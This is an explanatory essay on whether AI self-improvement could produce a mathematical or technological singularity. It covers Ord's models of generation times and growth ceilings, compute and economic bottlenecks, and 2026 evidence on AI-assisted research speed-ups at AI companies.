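In Jones's equation, AI software improves without limit by a finite date whenever the returns ratio is above 1. Ord argues that this result depends on two simplifications. First, the equation makes progress depend on a power of A, which leaves out milder kinds of acceleration. Second, it lets each improvement speed up research immediately, although a new AI system takes time to build. Without these simplifications, growth can still accelerate, but it is much less likely to reach infinity.

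### Acceleration without infinity

Ord replaces kA^p with any function of A, written f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth is super-exponential if the percentage rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit as A grows. Whether the curve also reaches infinity depends on how long the whole climb takes. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

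If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at that date. If it isn't, A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows. (f(A) must be positive all the way up, or growth stops.)

The equation dA/dt = A log A, which Kurzweil preferred, gives super-exponential growth that fails this test. A is squared in each equal interval, so it might go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is a double exponential. The table compares it with other equations when A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes a year:

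| dA/dt is proportional to | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | never |
| A log A | 0.58 years | 0.42 years | 0.32 years | never |
| A^1.1 | 0.93 years | 0.87 years | 0.81 years | year 15 |
| A^2 | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 0.13 years | year 2 |

With A log A, doubling times shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which has no finite total, so A never reaches infinity. With A^1.1, they shrink faster in the long run and add up to 15 years. Yet A log A growth is more explosive over any range that matters, because the A^1.1 curve stays behind it until A has doubled about 31,000 times, which no physical quantity could do.

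In 2003, Moravec looked for the exact border between growth that becomes infinite at a finite date and growth that does not. Squaring the logarithm in A log A made growth infinite at a finite date again. Multiplying A log A by the logarithm of the logarithm instead gave a triple exponential, which is faster than a double exponential but still finite at every date. Multiplying by further nested logarithms brings growth ever closer to the border without crossing it.

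Ord thinks A log A could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and they help one another a little, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A. But duplicated work or harder problems could easily weaken this feedback, so he considers this a narrow possibility as long as improvement is continuous. When improvement happens in rounds, it becomes the normal case.

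### Rounds of fixed length

The generation time is the time one round of the feedback loop takes, from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build. It can be decades for a new way of manufacturing chips, months for a better main training run, and seconds for a change to the software tools around a model. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so an AI that repeatedly redesigns its own tools will probably soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stays the same.

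Suppose every round takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first year, and has 53 digits by the end of the second. The doubling time falls from three months in the first round to about 17 days in the fourth. A is still finite after two years because only eight rounds have taken place and each added a finite amount. It would also be finite if each round added a larger finite amount. But in the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, A reaches infinity after three months.

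Ord turns this into a theorem. When improvement happens in rounds, A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
2. A grows without bound as the number of rounds increases.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. If the second fails, A stays below some limit even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and raise A past every finite level.

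Exceeding one condition by a huge margin doesn't make up for narrowly missing the other. In one of Ord's examples, generation times fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, A has 620 digits after just over two years but never becomes infinite. In his other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Here A becomes infinite shortly after year 100, but it has gained only about 69 by year 50, so people living through this process would find it far less dramatic than the first, which has no mathematical singularity.

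Models that keep growth continuous but add a delay give the same result. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed delay to Jones's equation, so that improved AI joins the research workforce only after deployment. They proved that with any such delay, however short, the model cannot reach infinity at a finite date. With illustrative figures and no delay, it reaches infinity after about 17 months. Adding a three-month delay means that AI software instead eventually squares its efficiency about every 6.4 months. The proof does not cover a system in which some other improvement feeds back instantly.

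The length of a development cycle limits how fast improvements can build on each other, even if research spending rises. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), the effect of an improvement grows from one cycle to the next when feedback is strong enough, much as neutrons multiply in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy. If the effect grows 1.5-fold per cycle and each cycle takes six months, it grows at most 2.25-fold a year, however much research is done within each cycle.

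### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

An early model shows how falling doubling times could produce a mathematical singularity. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years while people did the research, and that adding an equal number of AI researchers would cut the doubling time to two years. Cheaper computing would then make more AI researchers affordable, and they would shorten the doubling time further.

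How soon Solomonoff's equation reached infinity depended on spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as many AI researchers as there were human ones, it took 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51, so cutting spending a hundredfold made the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took such infinities as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

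Ord uses a simpler version in which AI does all the research and every doubling of computing speed makes the AI researchers think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next three take one year, six months and three months, and so on. The total approaches four years, so infinitely many doublings finish by then.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four still take 3.75 years, but after that there are four doublings a year, or 16-fold growth, for as long as the process lasts. Other floors give very different results:

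| Shortest possible doubling | Growth once the floor is reached | Total growth after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2-fold a year | 512-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold a year | about 540 million-fold |
| 1 month | about 4,100-fold a year | about 3 × 10^23-fold |
| no floor | none, since doublings keep getting shorter | infinite after 4 years |

At a steady doubling every two years, ten years would bring only 32-fold growth. So even with the one-year minimum, growth could accelerate a lot, though only for a short time.

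Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double each round. If successive generations of machines are 1, 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, and so on, and the first round takes a year, all the rounds together take about 1.6 years. If they are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, and so on, the total time grows without limit. Moravec found in 1999 that the border lay somewhere in this range, and was surprised that such modest growth could be enough. In Ord's restatement, the nth generation must be faster than the first by a factor of slightly more than n log n log log n, and so on through further logarithms. This requires only modest growth in speed, but the condition is demanding because it must hold forever, which means that generation times must approach zero.

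Training time is an obvious obstacle to shorter rounds. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put a leading model's training run at about three months in March 2025, when major releases were one to two years apart. It concluded that retraining would slow acceleration without stopping it, because a developer can use a more efficient training method to finish sooner instead of building a better model. It roughly estimated that, with retraining, software efficiency would have to double about six times, rather than five, for the pace of progress to double. The delay is worse if AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes months. In one simulation that starts with a 100-day training run, retraining lengthens the explosion from about 5 months to 16.

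Forethought and Ord disagree less than they seem to. Forethought's calculation allows training runs to keep getting shorter, given enough chips working in parallel, while Ord expects every such process to reach a minimum length. Shortening a run from 100 days to one takes fewer than seven doublings of efficiency, so the minimum for training could be far shorter than today's runs. Acceleration could then continue for quite a while before it ended.

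### From human speed to a plateau

A floor on generation time would not stop growth, only its acceleration. Ord considers such a floor particularly likely and infers this sequence:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace set by human researchers.
2. AI takes over more of the research and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Rounds stop getting shorter, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
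4. Capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose that each round improves AI by 10% and that rounds shorten from six months to a week, but no shorter. Growth would rise from 21% a year to about 140-fold a year and then stay there. A compulsory wait between rounds, like the one Amodei proposed, would set the minimum round length by rule and lower that final rate.

The third stage is exponential only if each round keeps improving AI by the same percentage. Ord finds this plausible, but Thorstad's objection that improvements get harder to find applies here too. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth eventually becomes linear, and if the additions shrink quickly enough, it levels off even without a fixed ceiling. The theorem distinguishes the possible kinds of growth but doesn't determine how much each round will achieve.

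Ord lists several ceilings that might end the process:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict chaotic events.
- Energy and materials are limited. The solar system has one star, and it would take a very long time to reach many others.
- The best possible silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural networks may fall far short of the best algorithms.
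- Training data may leave out whole kinds of skill, especially those that people can't put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it earlier.

An intelligence explosion could stop at one of the limits on this list, far below the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions could stop at different levels. Some discussions assume that only the limits of intelligence would end it, and so describe the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. A ceiling set by chips or neural networks may also be temporary. Burtsev shows that feedback can be strong for a while and then fade as one approach to AI nears its limit, and that a major scientific advance could extend the fast growth. If growth is 16-fold a year, a ceiling a thousand times higher lengthens the fast period by only about two and a half years.

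Knowledge about nature may have a limit too. In a model that Sandberg describes, the number of useful facts is finite and new ones get harder to find as fewer remain, so knowledge follows an S-curve.

### When infinity depends on the measure

Some measures of AI can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system does one-hour tasks and its reliability rises from 90% by one percentage point a month:

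| Month | Share of tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 8 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The second column follows a straight line and the third follows a hyperbola, but both describe the same system, which stops making mistakes on these tasks in month 10. Few real systems achieve this, but it is possible. Ord compares such cases to the edge of a black hole, where early equations contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

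METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time, behaves similarly. If the horizon were infinite, longer tasks of the tested kind would be no harder for the system than shorter ones. The system could still learn slowly from new examples or lack originality, and another system might do the same work with far less computing power. A longer horizon also doesn't by itself shorten the next round, because it measures the length of tasks a system can complete, not how fast it completes them.

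Infinite efficiency would be more impressive but also incomplete, because unlimited computing power may not help much where nobody can check the answers.

Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into a straight line, as with Elo ratings in chess, but it can't remove an infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Ord concludes that the test for a mathematical singularity gives the same answer on many different scales, although the test for super-exponential growth does not. The singularity test can give different answers when one measure can become infinite while another stops at a maximum.

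### What rising growth rates can show

A technological singularity does not require a mathematical singularity. If AI research went from human to machine speed within a few years and progress then continued at a constant percentage rate, people might find the change impossible to predict or manage. The amount of change would depend on how short each round of improvement can become and how many rounds happen before progress reaches a ceiling. The rounds do not have to become infinitely short or infinite in number.

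Rising growth rates alone don't show that a mathematical singularity is coming. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Economists' usual equation would suggest hyperbolic growth, but if the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so past data can't settle the question unless the observer already knows the form of the equation. Returns above the threshold are still limited evidence that the curve will reach infinity, and returns below it are limited evidence that it won't.

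Even telling acceleration from steady growth can take a long time. Li and colleagues studied this in a model without delays, where discoveries arrive at random and each makes the next one likely to come sooner. Their observer sees every discovery and knows both the starting pace and how much each discovery would speed things up. If each discovery improves AI by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error. That takes about 6.6 months, leaving about 10 months before capability becomes infinite. If each discovery doubles AI's capability, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months, leaving less than two months. Real observers know much less, so they would need longer.

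Ord suggests that regulators could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Regulators could use these figures to see whether rounds were still getting shorter, which they couldn't tell from capability scores alone.

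## Whether compute, experiments and the wider economy would hold growth back

Shorter rounds of improvement require computing power for experiments as well as more machine researchers, and turning the results into higher output or new medicines also takes factories, clinical trials and people. If any of these other inputs grows much more slowly than the supply of machine researchers, it could limit the pace of everything else.

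### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. Some methods that help a small model do little for a large one, so some tests have to use large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data and computing power as separate possible bottlenecks. It also divides computing power into what a company needs for experiments, for training its main model, and for running its AI researchers.

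A shortage of computing power matters less if extra thinking can replace it. A researcher with more time can design a better experiment, try an idea on a small model first, or reject it without a test. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Tadepalli applied to research tasks. Here it is the percentage by which companies increase computing power per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. The table shows what happens if computing power stays fixed, supposing that it and researchers start out contributing equally:

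| σ | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 35 | none |

If σ is below 1, research effort cannot pass a fixed limit, so a software intelligence explosion would stop unless ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find that exception implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1 and computing accounts for half of research effort, the returns ratio must exceed 2 for an explosion to occur. The usual threshold of 1 applies only if σ is above 1.

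Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power in calculations, σ was 2.58, which suggests that researchers and computing can easily replace each other. Because leading models also grew enormously, they also measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its leading model. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and suggests that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

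The same record can support both results because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper but training a leading model takes a thousand times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times as much as before. The companies shifted their spending towards compute, which became cheaper if it is measured in calculations, as we would expect if it could replace staff, but more expensive if it is measured in experiments, as we would expect if the companies could not do without it.

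Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so the estimate near zero depends heavily on it. The estimate of 2.58 uses better data, but it dropped to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They also point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, adjusting for model size should have made no difference.

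How much compute holds back AI research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. That alone wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because the small tests would still have to grow along with the models. AI that kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests would ease it. More efficient software would not, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and the main training run by the same factor.

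If experiments do set the pace, the supply of chips matters more than the number of AI researchers. Figures from Genewein and colleagues for hardware spending and computing power per dollar imply that the computing power bought for AI grows almost fourfold a year. A company whose computing power grew that fast could run almost four times as many full-size experiments as the year before if its models stayed the same size, but no more than the year before if its models grew at the same rate. Progress limited in this way could be fast, but it would accelerate only if the supply of chips did.

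### Machines that produce ideas

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) modelled an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. If machines produce all the goods while people still do the research, growth speeds up without limit, but output stays finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, output can become infinite in a finite time.

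The second result comes from an equation much like Jones's:

dA/dt = K A^φ

A is technology and K is the stock of machines doing research. Better technology leads to more machines, so K rises roughly in line with A, and the equation behaves like dA/dt = A^(1+φ). Aghion and colleagues therefore get a mathematical singularity whenever φ is above 0. When researchers don't duplicate one another's work, this is the same condition as a returns ratio above 1.

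The Baumol effect changes this result if people have to keep doing some essential part of the research. If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, growth is faster than it would otherwise be but settles at a steady rate. Growth is limited, as Aghion and colleagues put it, by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, concludes from the model that growth accelerates rapidly only if machines do all of the inventing. Tadepalli's later model shows that this condition is too strict, since growth can also explode if the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. Whether growth explodes therefore depends heavily on how fast machines take over tasks, and two papers from 2026 make very different assumptions about that speed.

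### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide the economy into tasks that either workers or machines can do. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, so plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another, and any task can be a "weak link". Software accounts for about 2% of US output. At that value of σ, machines that did all current software tasks with infinite productivity would raise total output by less than 1%. If machines did the same for half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of output, total output would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, total output in the second case would more than triple.

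These calculations hold everything else constant, so they leave out what the replaced workers might do next. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks and increased the work done there by half, output would rise by almost 80%. That is about thirty years of growth at 2% a year, but it would still be a one-off gain.

Jones and Tonetti then let the process feed on itself. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in production and research, and higher output pays for more research. They consider two scenarios:

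| | Like US business since 1950 | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly productivity growth of machines at a given task, above that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | explodes after 2100 | infinite income by about 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | falls eventually to about 0.5% | falls eventually to about 0.5% |

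In the slower scenario, growth would look the same for about 75 years whether or not people keep some tasks forever, so growth figures from that period could not show which outcome to expect.

The slower scenario is also closer to an explosion than its growth rates alone would indicate. Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the feedback for the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth explodes if this strength is above 1, and it is 0.95 in the slower scenario and 2.06 in the faster one. At 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

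The evidence behind these numbers is thin, and Jones and Tonetti describe their figures as preliminary. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. When they halved the resulting rate of automation, the minimum advantage of machines over people in US business fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti expect automation too late, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

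### Feedback from one field to another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more dramatic result. In its model, progress in one research field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field.

Links between fields can strengthen the feedback. As a simplified case, suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip performance. Neither field could sustain acceleration alone. But the amount of research that machines can do depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore brings 1.2 doublings of research effort, which is above the threshold of one, so growth accelerates.

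Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. It reaches a singularity within six years. The researchers also find that bottlenecks do not change this result as long as machines take over tasks fast enough.

Three assumptions account for much of the difference between the papers. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on decades of US industry data, while Davidson and colleagues start with software research already fully automated. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, with a returns ratio of about a third, whereas Davidson and colleagues let software improve at its own, much faster rate and speed up other fields. Finally, weak links are severe in Jones and Tonetti's model, and people keep doing many of the essential tasks for decades.

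Even so, in both papers weak links delay an explosion, and automating them quickly enough would allow one. Jones and Tonetti's history is a poor guide if AI can learn most tasks within a few years. But the six years in the other simulation begin only once software research needs no people, and AI companies have not reached that point. It is therefore better evidence that feedback between fields can be powerful than that a singularity is six years away.

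Chips are the most important link between AI software and the physical economy. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that better software could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The feedback loops that seem most likely to sustain acceleration therefore also depend most on factories.

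Even in chip design, it is hard to say how much time machines have saved, because the public record does not show how much they shortened comparable projects. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) describes a series of tools since the 1980s that made it easier to check designs, generate variants and simulate whole systems. AI agents now propose, repair and verify designs too, but their success on benchmarks does not establish that the designs become working chips.

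Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of aligning AI, and slow automation. They judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, though they left some questions open, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

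### What thinking can shorten

Drug development involves both kinds of delay. The times below are invented for illustration, and the last column supposes that AI makes thinking almost instantaneous:

| Step | Years now | What would still take time | Years with very fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a compound | 3 | very little | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 | cells and animals responding | 1 |
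| Trials in people | 6 | recruiting patients and waiting for effects | 4 |
| Official approval | 1 | legal procedures and a decision | 0.5 |
| Total | 12 | | 5.5 |

Each drug would arrive about twice as fast, however clever the AI became. The number of drugs could rise much more, because developers can test many at once. If one drug in ten now survives its trials, an AI that could pick the successful ones in advance would produce ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials. Any further increase would need more patients, doctors and hospitals. Medicine could therefore make a large jump after several years without continuing to accelerate.

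Legal delays are the easiest of these to change. In 2020, developers and regulators overlapped steps that normally follow one another, and regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Biological delays are harder to avoid. A computer simulation might replace some trials, but regulators would first need evidence that it predicted what happens in real patients, and collecting it would take more trials.

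### Nordhaus's tests

If faster AI research spread through the economy, there should be signs of it before growth exploded. Nordhaus (2017) proposed tests for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of an article published in 2021. His model concerns production rather than research. He assumes that information technology improves rapidly and examines whether it can replace labour and other inputs. If σ is above 1, the economy relies more and more on the input that improves fastest, and growth keeps rising. If σ is below 1, improvements in computers eventually stop adding to growth.

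In one of Nordhaus's simulations, σ is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth explodes after about 70 years. Almost all income goes to the owners of capital, but wages also grow extremely fast because labour gets a tiny share of a vast output.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) revised the tests. This table compares its results, as of 1 July 2026, with those of Nordhaus, whose US data ended around 2015:

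| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | unclear, σ is near 1 | dropped as hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | no | neutral |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | yes | strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | no | dropped because the ratio could eventually fall |
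| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | yes | mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss a surge in productivity | no | dropped for now as hard to measure |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would raise overall growth. In US data since 1929, they had shifted it slightly the other way, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

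Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that level when capital's share of income passes 80%. He extended recent trends to estimate that the share would reach 80% around 2100, and concluded that a singularity was not near. This is a weak way to date an acceleration, because a straight line through the early years of an accelerating process puts its later stages too far in the future.

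The Stanford lab added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. Two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence, and six, including output growth, were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall. It compares each indicator with what it would expect if the earlier trend had levelled off in 2010, so an indicator can count as "strong evidence" just by continuing to rise at its old pace.

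Tests of the whole economy would also be slow to detect a software intelligence explosion. With software at about 2% of output and severe weak links, AI software could improve enormously before it changed these figures much. The lack of decisive evidence therefore counts against a singularity already under way in the whole economy, but we can infer little from it about the feedback inside AI companies.

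### A singularity in software alone

Suppose AI software became a thousand times more efficient in a few years, while knowledge elsewhere grew two or three times as fast as before. This would be a software intelligence explosion, and it might produce the superhuman minds that Vinge considered decisive. It would not by itself be a technological singularity, because people could probably still follow the advances in medicine, energy and manufacturing, even though these would be unusually fast.

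Human affairs could still change beyond prediction even if the growth of knowledge did not accelerate much. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, although calling the resulting upheaval a technological singularity would stretch the term.

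A software explosion might also soon spread beyond software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats software as one of three important feedback loops in AI development, and companies would have strong reasons to use much better AI to design chips, robots and automated laboratories. The timing of the wider acceleration would then depend mainly on how quickly people allowed those machines to be built and tested, and on how much of the remaining work the machines could do.

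## Whether AI has begun to speed up the growth of knowledge

If research by machines is the new paradigm that Alexander was waiting for, growth should speed up first inside AI companies, then in other sciences, and only later in the productivity figures. So far the evidence of a speed-up fits that order, as it is fairly good for AI research, mixed for other fields and almost absent for the economy.

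### Research inside AI companies

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has had a closer look than any other outside group. Between August and October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

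The main public evidence is a capability index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance, and AI assistance raised that to about 2 times, a gain of two-thirds.

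Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it could exaggerate real progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look faster by comparison.

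Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to overstate its speed. But METR found that the company's earlier public risk report, in August, had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's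 early warning threshold.

OpenAI has published figures on the work itself. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the company estimates that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Success varies greatly with the type of work. Two of the rates below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT:

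| Type of work | Tasks that agents complete by themselves |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

If these five kinds of work took equal amounts of a researcher's time and failed attempts took none, agents would take over 48% of the work and the researcher could do almost twice as much. In practice, failures do take time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to find and correct.

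OpenAI is also turning money into research labour on a large scale, as Alexander imagined. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, or almost $900,000 a year. The tenth of researchers who used the most each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers assigned credit for two recent models. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.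 Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude, the company's AI model, can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing goals.

An OpenAI researcher quoted by Infobae had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in ideas for much longer.

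### A single speed-up or a feedback loop

A company that doubles its pace of progress once and stays at that pace has not started an intelligence explosion. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to improve AI, including one that only multiplies the speed of progress or soon dies out, but many public arguments use the phrase to mean an explosion. Tadepalli reserves "explosion" for acceleration that sustains itself while chips and human staff are held fixed. Neither was fixed at Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026.

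The companies' measures of activity have risen much more than their measures of progress:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Productivity that Anthropic's staff report, compared with working without AI | about 12-fold |
| Agent time per researcher at OpenAI, May to October | about 11-fold |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic, compared with 2021–2024 | 8-fold |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9-fold |
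| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4-fold |
| Growth of OpenAI's version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate | 1.2-fold |

The first figure comes from informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this figure is double what staff reported for an earlier model a few months before. The last figure compares 16.4 points a year since August 2025 with 14 points a year since late 2024. The small gap between these rates means little, because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ.

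Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic assumptions to the eightfold rise in code and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. Suppose, for example, that coding and all other research work are equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI instead needs four times as many lines as a person to do the same job, the useful increase in code in this example is only twofold, and output rises by about 40%.

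OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, a team that lost 40% of its people would do 60% as much work, so agents would have to raise output by at least two-thirds to justify the trade. If people duplicate some of one another's work, as in Jones's equation with λ at 0.6, a gain of 36% would be enough. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest a speed-up much closer to METR's estimate than to the twelvefold figure.

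Part of the speed-up comes from inputs that cannot keep growing so fast. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents rose 62% between September and October. At that monthly rate, it would grow more than 300-fold in another year, to about $780,000 a day. A company may gain a lot by going from almost no agents to several per researcher, but it can make that change only once.

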